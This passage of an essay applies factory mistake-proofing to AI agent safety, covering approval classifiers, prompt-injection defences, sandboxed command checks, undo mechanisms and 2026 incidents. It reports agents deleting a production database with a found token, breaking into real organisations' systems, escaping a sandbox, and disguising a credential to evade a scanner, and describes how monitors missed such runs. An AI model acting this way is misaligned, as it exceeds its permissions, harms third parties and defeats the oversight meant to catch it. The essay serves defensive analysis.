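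| Checker | Bad calls caught, of 10 | Good calls stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 9.3 | about 849 | 1.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | about 40 | 17% |

The second stage lets through one bad call in ten but avoids stopping about 800 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong block does compared with a missed call.

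The harm from a wrong block depends mostly on what happens next. A 5% false-positive rate gives a 92% chance of at least one wrong block in a run of 50 good calls, assuming the blocks are independent. If each block ended the run, the agent would rarely finish a task of that length. At a 0.4% rate, the chance is 18%, which would still be a nuisance. In auto mode a wrong block usually leads to one retry, so the agent can finish a long task despite several wrong blocks.

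If the blocked calls were sent to a person to recover the good ones, the reviewer would face about 509 requests, nine of them bad. The checker would have found nearly all the bad calls, but a reviewer who did no better than the testers in Anthropic's study would stop about one of the nine and approve the other eight.

### Stopping attacks without stopping the work

The trade-off between blocking and usefulness is sharper when an agent has to read text from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent may mistake them for the user's. A defence that removes all suspicious text can also remove what the agent needs for its task.

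*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that starts from the proposed call. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools that it may need next. If it then proposes a different tool, ActGuard searches the earlier tool results for text that pushed it towards that choice. If it proposes a tool it predicted, ActGuard looks for where the call's arguments, such as an address or a link, came from. A verifier model decides whether the passages found are malicious. ActGuard hides only the malicious passages, and the agent writes its call again.

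The table shows results on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. All the scores come from runs that contained an attack.

| Defence | User's task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| ProtectAI, a filter for suspicious text | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL, which restricts what the agent may do | 0% | 0% |
| ActGuard | 47.5% | 2.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks under it, so its perfect security score means very little here. Wang and colleagues ran the competing defences themselves, on tasks that require an agent to change its plans partway through, which suits ActGuard's design. On AgentDojo, whose tasks are shorter, the agent completed 22.9% of tasks with ProtectAI's filter and 59.9% with ActGuard.

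ActGuard was also tested with different verifiers. With GPT-5-mini, it found 97.4% of the malicious passages, and 87.5% of the passages it flagged were malicious. With GPT-4o-mini, it found 98.5% of the malicious passages, but only 69.0% of the passages it flagged were malicious. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%, while the share of successful attacks hardly changed. The weaker verifier hid more harmless text, including some the agent needed.

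ActGuard is the closest of these checks to what Shingo reportedly called vertical source inspection, because it traces a bad call to an earlier step and removes the cause there. It may still miss an attack if the verifier mistakes the malicious text for an ordinary instruction.

### Judging the call and checking the conditions

An approval step comes before the harm, as Shingo wanted, but it is only a weak form of source inspection. An approver who only reads a command judges what the model wrote and doesn't test the other conditions a good result depends on, whereas GM's wire touched the nut itself.

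*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. The project's Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it also removes the source code and its history. An approver who reads only the command can't tell which of these it will do.

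The CAPER system saves a copy of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the original with the network switched off. It records what the command changed, which secrets it read and what it tried to connect to. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, CAPER restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

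Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly destroys files. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, and CAPER blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Approvers that read only text tended to block both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. Having a model predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observing the effects reduced both.

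The tests suit CAPER because a deleted file is easy to observe. Each system ran each task only once. One of the six systems was auto mode with a different model as its classifier, so its score doesn't measure Anthropic's product. CAPER blocks the network because it can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, so an agent whose job is to send emails would need some other check.

Anthropic has also begun to check conditions in the world that are not part of the proposal. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the project's files. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases. The miss rate on those cases then fell from 12% to 7%.

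An approver with better information still makes a judgment. A wire works the same at the end of a shift as at the start, while a person's judgment gets worse with every approval prompt. A classifier doesn't tire, but it can mistake a vague request for permission, and its output doesn't show the mistake. An engineer can at least list in advance the faults a wire won't detect, such as a nut of the wrong size.

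Defenders of approval steps can reply that many of these actions require judgment because nobody can write a rule for them in advance. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) supports them. It examined security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code, and estimated that the tool's built-in permission controls could enforce at most 16.6% of them. A control can block a command or a folder, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. Shingo's devices have the same limitation because they need a known right answer.

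The reply is strongest for questions about what a user wants, such as whether Ana meant to have her account erased. It is weaker for questions of fact in the same call, such as whose record 4471 is, because a model that judges the whole call at once may make a mistake that an exact comparison would avoid. An approval step works best after software has checked the facts, so the approver only has to judge what the user intended.

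People may also be better at judging some things than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with its finding that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless reviewers do much better when they see only a few serious requests. In the closest comparison the study offers, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

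## Checks made right after a step, and actions that can or cannot be undone

Some bad calls get past every check made before execution. Anthropic's classifier missed about one overeager action in six. Once such a call has run, only a later check can find the damage, and how much that check helps depends on whether anyone can still undo the action by then.

### Tests by the agent and tests by someone else

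After the shop's agent rewrites the function that pays refunds, it can immediately run the project's tests, which is a self-check. A review by a second agent is a successive check, and so is a review by a pipeline, a server that rebuilds and tests the program whenever somebody adds code.

Shingo preferred self-checks partly because the feedback is faster, which matters for agents too. Suppose the pipeline takes 20 minutes and the agent makes a change every two minutes. By the time the pipeline reports a failure, the agent has made ten more changes, and some may rely on the faulty one. Tests run in the agent's own session can return results before it starts the next change. Shingo's other reason, that people would rather discover their own mistakes, has no obvious counterpart for a language model.

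A self-check is less independent, though. If the agent wrongly believes that the shop doesn't refund delivery charges, it may write that belief into both the function and its test, and the test will pass, even when a pipeline runs it again. The pipeline runs on a clean machine, so it would catch a change that depends on a program installed only on the agent's computer. A second agent that receives the original request, but not the first agent's reasoning, has a better chance of noticing the missing delivery charge. If both agents use the same model, they may still misread the request in the same way.

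### Böckeler's sensors

Birgitta Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried many such checks on one project and described the results in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). She had coding agents, mostly running Claude Sonnet and Cursor's composer-2, rebuild an internal dashboard from scratch. The dashboard uses data from four outside services to show community managers how active their chat groups are. She gave the agents hardly any written advice about code quality because she wanted to see how well they would do with feedback alone.

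She calls the checks sensors, and they ran at three points.

| When | What ran |
|---|---|
| During the coding session | A type checker, rules on style and security, rules on which parts of the program may use which others, tests, mutation testing, and a search for passwords and keys before each commit |
| In the pipeline, after the change joined the shared code | The same automatic checks, on a clean machine |
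| Repeatedly, at longer intervals | Reviews by a language model of security, data handling and the structure of the code, and a report on ageing libraries |

Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether any test then fails. It needs a lot of computing, so Böckeler started it by hand instead of running it continuously.

She also rewrote many of the error messages to include instructions for fixing the problem. One rule forbade the code that calls outside services from using the layer above it, and its message described how the layers fit together. The agent broke rules like this a few times and corrected itself after reading the message. Because of limits on the length of files and functions, the agent split long ones into smaller pieces, but in the web pages this meant passing values through increasingly long chains of components.

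Böckeler also let the agent suppress a warning if it gave a reason, or raise some thresholds slightly if it judged that rewriting the code was unnecessary. It often raised the limit on how many branches a function may contain, but it suggested good rewrites when she pressed it. She later found that this rule lacked the instruction to raise the limit only as a rare exception. A factory would hesitate to let workers widen the gauge that checks their own parts. Her arrangement at least recorded every exception, and she found the exceptions a good place to start her own review.

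Several problems got past the checks in the session:

- Three routes into the server had almost identical code, so a general change would have to be made three times.
- Two pages requested data from the server in the same way, but the agent wrote the third page differently.
- The agent had to edit more than 40 files when Böckeler changed how users pick a date range.
- A piece of login code sat in a part of the program that should only have connected other parts. It supplied made-up data when the user wasn't logged in.
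- One file had no tests of its own, although the tests executed every statement in it. Thirteen deliberate changes to that file went undetected.

Most of these problems involve several files that can each look fine alone, so sensors that examine one file at a time miss them. Counts of which files use which others didn't help much either. When Böckeler gave a model only these counts, it flagged a component's design, which she had chosen on purpose. A model that reviewed the code itself, with better instructions, found most of the problems on the list. A second run of that review found another issue that the first had missed.

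This is one developer's experience with one application. Böckeler published few counts and had no version built without sensors for comparison, so readers can't tell how many errors the sensors prevented. Her evidence about what they missed is stronger, because she names the flaws. She also worries that passing so many checks creates a false sense of security.

The review found the flaws while they could still be repaired, even though most of the application existed by then. Version control keeps every committed version of each file, so a late repair to code is fairly safe. But once a password reaches a shared repository, deleting the line doesn't remove it from copies other people have made, and the owner has to replace the password. Böckeler lists the search for passwords among her sensors, but it runs before the commit and can block the commit, which makes it source inspection of that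 step.

### Guides and sensors

In an earlier article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler pairs sensors with guides, which steer the agent before it acts. Sensors observe the result and help the agent correct it. Guides include files of coding conventions and scripts that set up new projects in the standard way. She argues that an agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, while an agent with only guides gets no feedback on whether its rules worked.

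Sensors match informative inspection closely, particularly when their messages explain the correction. Guides match source inspection only in their timing. A conventions file that specifies absolute paths doesn't check any calls, so an agent that ignores it can still use a relative path. The file resembles the instructions to be careful that Shingo wanted to replace with devices. The setup script is closer to the first of Tsuda's approaches, arranging the work so that mistakes are less likely.

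The pair therefore has no distinct place for a check that tests a condition and blocks the action if the condition isn't met. This omission matters little when an agent edits files, because a sensor can find a bad edit and the agent can redo it, but it would matter much more for an agent that deletes customer records.

Böckeler also says that whenever a problem recurs, someone should improve the guides or sensors to make it less likely. This corresponds to Shingo's long route, and the first few defects still occur. She leaves open whether a sensor that never fires indicates good code or poor detection. The hospital with the broken pin on its oxygen regulator could have asked the same question. In her view, neither automatic checks nor model reviews reliably catch misunderstood instructions, and no sensor can establish that a program is correct if nobody specified what it should do.

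### Whether agents notice their own errors

A self-check works only if the agent can recognise a problem. Research from 2023 and 2024 suggested that language models were bad at this. Models that reviewed their own answers often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse, though they did better with outside evidence, such as the result of running their code.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested one possible reason in a controlled experiment. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to audit its work. In the other versions of the test, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic problems, with 30 trials for each of 12 combinations of model and problem type.

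The table shows how often five of the models explicitly rejected the wrong claim in arithmetic problems.

| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Also as a user message | Also as a tool result | Also as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

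The claim was equally wrong in every column, so the models must have been able to recognise the error more often than they did when the claim was their own. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations, but not for gpt-oss-20B, which reasons at length before answering. All these models are at least a year old, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. Relabelling made errors visible but did not make the final answers more accurate. The models had often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the mistake.

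The experiment also didn't test outside evidence, because the added message repeated the claim and gave no reason to doubt it, whereas a failed test gives the agent evidence of an error. The experiment does lend some support to successive checks, because a second agent receives the first one's work as somebody else's text. By default, the models adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but they lost that resistance when Chen and colleagues told them to trust the claim without verifying it. A reviewing agent told to rely on the first agent's summary might be just as easy to mislead.

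Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents doing longer tasks, in which they receive a screenshot or message after each action. The study was observational and had no comparison group without this feedback. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

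The agents recovered without help from 725 (52%) of the 1,403 errors in these runs. The recovery rate was 55% on desktop tasks, ranging from 46% to 66% across the three models, and 33% on web tasks. The web runs used a different agent and a different model, and their records lacked screenshots that might have shown further recoveries, so the difference may not come from the tasks. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every label. The researchers could read the models' explanations, which may have influenced them.

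About half of the errors remained uncorrected even though the agents received feedback after each action. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent got past the error but showed no sign of having identified it. The definition of recovery also includes reaching the goal by a valid alternative path, so an agent could meet it while the damage from its first attempt remained.

Duan and colleagues propose predicting whether an agent will recover and intervening only when it probably won't. Their predictor scored 9% better, in relative terms, than the best existing method. Their approach seems sensible when an agent types text into the wrong field, since waiting wastes only a few steps. But if the agent deletes data that can't be restored, a good chance that it will notice its error helps little.

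### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway.

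To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production volume without confirmation, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

Written rules had not prevented the deletion. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, the project's rules prohibited guessing, and prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, rightly warns against treating this "confession" as evidence of the cause. A model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so the session record is better evidence.

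The agent may have guessed at a fact that software could have checked. Looking up which environment used the volume would have been source inspection of the deletion, and so would checking whether a token meant for domain names should be deleting storage.

Crane and Railway gave different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the volume, so they disappeared with it, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. He restored that copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the deletion had extended to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of hardware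 failure or the loss of a data centre.

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the missing data was recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes from when he and Crane got in touch. But when Crane published his post, he had been waiting for more than 30 hours, and Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

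Other customers had received less hopeful answers. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a customer describes deleting the wrong volume on 13 April with the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and the thread does not mention any recovery. In another thread from the spring, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), an employee wrote that Railway kept no automatic backups of volumes beyond a 48-hour grace period.

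These replies are hard to reconcile with the existence of the disaster backups. Support staff may not have known about the backups, or Railway may have reserved them for its own failures and made an exception for PocketOS, whose story had reached millions of readers. In either case, a customer planning for a mistake could not have relied on the backups.

Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through its programming interface, or API, would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Deletions through the dashboard already worked that way. Abdelwahab reports that Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and planned to make each token's permissions clearer.

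Railway (2025) added the dashboard's 48-hour hold on deleting whole projects after customers repeatedly asked to get back projects they had deleted by accident. A year later, the API still deleted volumes immediately, and the agent happened to use the API.

Crane notified Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. An automatic check could have raised the alarm within seconds, but that would not have brought the data back. Böckeler's review found tangled code long after the agent had written it, and she could still have the agent rewrite it. If an agent damaged a committed file, a test that failed the next morning would be soon enough, because the previous version could be restored. After a permanent deletion, the same test could only help people prevent another one.

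Some companies don't get their data back. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, so the show couldn't air.

### Undo and delayed deletion

Tsuda's scheme also includes limiting the influence of mistakes, and *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* describes two ways to do this. One is to make correction easy, as a word processor's undo command does. The other is decoupling, which separates the step where people tend to make errors from the point where an error becomes irreversible. A recycle bin does this for deleted files, and Railway's 48-hour delay does it for deleted volumes.

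Neither is a form of inspection, but both change what inspection after a step can achieve, and they weaken Shingo's claim that only a check before the step can prevent defects. The chapter calls effortless correction "nearly as good as not committing errors at all."

Shingo's method can accommodate decoupling. If the defect is permanent loss, a deletion with a 48-hour delay hasn't caused it yet, so a check during the delay still comes before the harm and counts as source inspection of the final erasure. On this reading, the delay lengthens the gap between error and defect that Shingo's method depends on.

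The reply doesn't work for a restored backup. PocketOS lost its data and then recovered it, so it repaired a defect. A stricter follower of Shingo would add that the repair left some harm in place, because the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would have protected the data, but the service would probably still have been without its database from the moment the volume disappeared until someone reversed the deletion.

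For smaller changes the distinction hardly matters. If software restores record 4471 a second after the shop's agent deletes it, Shingo would still count one defect, but the stranger will never know and the shop will have little reason to care.

How long an action needs to stay reversible depends on how quickly people notice the mistake. People notice an outage quickly, so 48 hours is plenty for a deleted production database. The stranger's missing record is a silent failure, and perhaps nobody will notice it until the stranger next logs in. Suppose customers log in at random times, once every 60 days on average.

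| How long the record stays recoverable | Chance that the stranger logs in during that time |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | about 3% |
| 30 days | about 39% |
| 90 days | about 78% |

If a check ran right after each deletion and compared the record's email address with the one on the request, 48 hours would be enough here too. Such a check is useful because the deletion can be undone, and without the check nobody would know to undo it.

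Keeping deleted data also has a drawback. Ana asked the shop to erase her data, but with a 90-day retention period it stays on the shop's disks for three more months. An agent with broad permissions may also be able to empty the recycle bin. PocketOS's agent bypassed the dashboard's delay by using a different route to the same operation, so the delay should be built into the operation itself.

### Undo for agents

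Several papers from 2026 try to build undo into agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting off the latest messages. Changes to the world are harder to undo, and the paper sorts actions into those that change nothing, such as a search, those that can be exactly reversed, and those whose effects are impractical to undo. The available tools largely determine which kinds of action a task involves, so a developer can work out before the agent starts where a check after the step will come too late.

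*Cordon* (2026) applies the idea of a database transaction to everything an agent does. It treats changes to local files and settings as reversible while the transaction is open. Messages, network requests and other effects that outsiders can observe can't be reversed, so the system has to hold them back until it decides to release them. That decision should take into account whether the agent has authority for the effect and whether its content comes from a valid source. The shop could likewise hold the agent's emails in an outbox, since it can't take back a sent email and can only apologise in another one.

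*Parallax* (2026) saves the state of the system before any destructive action, as CAPER does with the agent's workspace, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach outsiders. Separating reversible from irreversible actions might also reduce reviewer fatigue. If 290 of an agent's 300 actions are reversible and the other 10 are emails to customers, a person who approves only the emails gets 10 requests instead of 300. This reduction depends on sorting the actions correctly, and PocketOS's agent would apparently have misclassified its deletion.

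When an action has no exact reverse, a system can sometimes compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. Suppose the shop's agent charges a card, reserves the last lamp in stock and then finds that no courier delivers to the address. The system would release the lamp and then refund the card. The customer gets the money back, but another buyer may have given up on the lamp in the meantime.

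The other system, STRATUS (2026), makes changes in limited batches and records its actions. A separate Undo Agent reverses a batch if a measure of the situation's severity triggers an abort. *POLAR* objects that neither system presents its rollback plan in a form that people can examine beforehand, so they can audit a rollback only after it has run. A compensating action written by a language model can be wrong, like any other call it proposes. For example, it could refund the wrong card, and that refund would then have to be reversed.

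Most research on long-running agents doesn't go this far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on such agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified, about 6%. Many of those works presumably concern what an agent remembers, not what it does, so the share may be higher among systems that take real actions. The survey found no work that tested whether a system could roll back a tool's outside effects after the agent's permission had lapsed.

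The survey also describes a fault that undo can introduce. If software restarts an agent from an earlier point, the agent loses its record of what it did after that point, but its effects outside the software remain. An agent that had already paid a supplier may pay again. The usual protection is a reference number that the agent saves before the first attempt and sends with every attempt, so the bank can recognise a repeat and refuse it before any money moves.

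## Reviewing logs afterwards: two unauthorised-access cases from 2026

When a bad call gets past every check before and right after it runs, the log may hold the only remaining evidence of it. The shop's log would accurately show that record 4471 was deleted, but someone would have to compare the entry with Ana's request to notice that the record wasn't hers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old logs and found that their agents had entered other organisations' systems weeks or months earlier.

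### What a log holds and who reads it

Developers of agents usually keep a transcript, which is a fuller log than the shop's. It contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call and result. Transcripts can be very long. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic reports that the runs in which its models broke into real systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and at least one included more than 1,800 actions.

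The cheapest way to review transcripts is with a program that searches for a pattern, such as a public web address. A language model can judge what the agent was doing but costs more per transcript, and a person costs more still. Anthropic ran a pattern search for signs of internet access on 481 million transcripts, then had Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that it picked out. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work.

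The alternative is to read a sample. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Shingo objected to sampling in factories because rare defects slip between the samples, and his objection is stronger here because the bad runs were so rare. Anthropic's first full search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of those runs involved the same organisation, and the other two involved one organisation each. The table gives the chance that a random sample would have included these runs, assuming the reviewer recognised every bad run in it.

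| Share of runs sampled | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including a run for all three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A sample works much better if the reviewer looks for the condition that allows the harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an internet connection that should have been closed. A 1% sample would include about ten of them, and a reviewer who checked only for a connection would almost certainly find the fault. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the true number must be higher than six unless every agent with an open connection went on to break into something.

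Reading every run also depends on knowing which runs exist. Anthropic relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts for its first search, and the agent missed a batch. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November, reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public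 data from another agency. The portal also refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way in that needed no account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal didn't hold any. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took to notify the government. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access.

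OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the event. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it discovered the access on 11 August, so it took 54 days to find the problem and another 30 to report it. It found the access during a review of billions of runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI sent the notification to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

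For the portal, OpenAI's review was only judgment inspection during those 30 days. OpenAI had separated the bad run from the others, but the people who could repair the portal didn't know about it. Anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime. The email turned the review into informative inspection, because Services Australia then began to repair and harden the portal, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform.

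On 9 October the Trump administration said it would require AI companies to notify affected parties of incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Such a rule could shorten the 30-day delay but not the 54-day one.

### The connection nobody had tested

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted the company to examine its own transcripts. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July.

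All three happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Neither company had tested the connection before the runs.

In one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it before the registry's automatic checks removed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the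 company's systems. In the third exercise an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, later worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

A small program could have tested the missing condition in seconds. Before each run, it would try to reach an outside address from the test machine and block the exercise if the connection succeeded. This would be source inspection, much like GM's wire in the welding electrode, except that a successful connection would prevent the run instead of allowing it.

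Anthropic stresses that it found the incidents through its own proactive review. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, replies in a letter that the earliest of the three went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The dates support this criticism. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either, so their logs were no better a safeguard.

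### One fault in many runs

An agent's mistakes spread differently from a worker's because a company can run thousands of copies of the same agent with the same tools, and any fault in the tools affects every copy.

Suppose 500 shops each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy handles four erasure requests a day. The agent's search function returns only the first customer with a given name, and one request in 1,000 leads the agent to delete the wrong customer's record. Together the copies delete two wrong records a day. The total before somebody fixes the search is the number of copies, times the daily requests per copy, times the error rate, times the number of days until the fix.

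| Time until someone finds the fault | Wrong deletions, one shop | Wrong deletions, 500 shops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.004 | 2 |
| 7 days | 0.03 | 14 |
| 54 days, as with the Medicare access | 0.2 | 108 |

A single shop could easily go 54 days without harming anyone, but the 500 shops together would harm 108 strangers in that time. If deleted records stayed recoverable for 48 hours, the shops could restore the records of only about the last four of those people.

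Anthropic's incidents followed this pattern on a small scale. The January break-in and the three later ones happened in exercises from the same partner, with the same kind of open connection. If someone had read the first transcript in January and checked the partner's other exercises, the later break-ins would probably not have happened.

When runs start at the same time, even an instant review can come too late. If a company launches 1,000 ten-hour runs at once, all of them may have used the fault by the time a reviewer finishes the first transcript. It is safer to do one run and read its log before starting the rest. Anthropic now asks its partners to do something close to this, by first having the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, under close human supervision and without internet access.

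### How well reviewers find bad actions

Even a reviewer with the right transcript can misjudge it. Anthropic tested this by running one of its offline monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

For the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the design of auto mode's classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations.

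The research model's run gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged it, but probably only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was doing. The calls and results alone didn't raise a flag. So a reviewer that always reads the reasoning would miss Mythos 5, and one that never reads it would miss the research model. Reviewing each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both but raised more false alarms. For the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

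Anthropic also replayed the three runs through auto mode's classifier. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. Three incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, and denial rates on bad runs mean little without the rate on harmless ones. Still, the classifier did far worse on the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying than on the other two.

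Anthropic's automated monitors also look for faulty training environments (the simulated tasks models practise on), and a person decides what to do about each flag. By the spring of 2026, flaws were appearing faster than staff could handle them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. AHRQ's warning about too many alarms in hospitals fits this case well.

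Reviewers can also get the cause wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to the open connection and to the models' sincere belief that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models wrote. It had since rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Closing the connection was the right fix under both explanations, but a company that accepted the July one would not have corrected the model's behaviour.

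### What the companies changed

When a log review leads to a new check before the next run, that check is a source inspection. Some of the companies' changes are such checks, while others act only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI made its changes before it found the Medicare access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes staff trials of a model built to work on its own for long periods. In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public site as well. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other developers had already copied the idea. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to stop the scanner recognising it.

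OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of individual actions. Anthropic made its changes after the July incidents. The table lists the main new checks at both companies.

| Change | When it acts | Kind of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: verify that the sandbox is sealed | Before every evaluation | Source |
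| Anthropic: confirm that the exercise has a solution | Before the evaluation | Source |
| Anthropic: classifier that blocks attempts to escape the sandbox | Before the proposed call runs | Source for that call, if the classifier judges correctly |
| Anthropic: monitor that ends a run when it leaves its scope | After the violation, before any later action | Informative if someone then fixes the cause |
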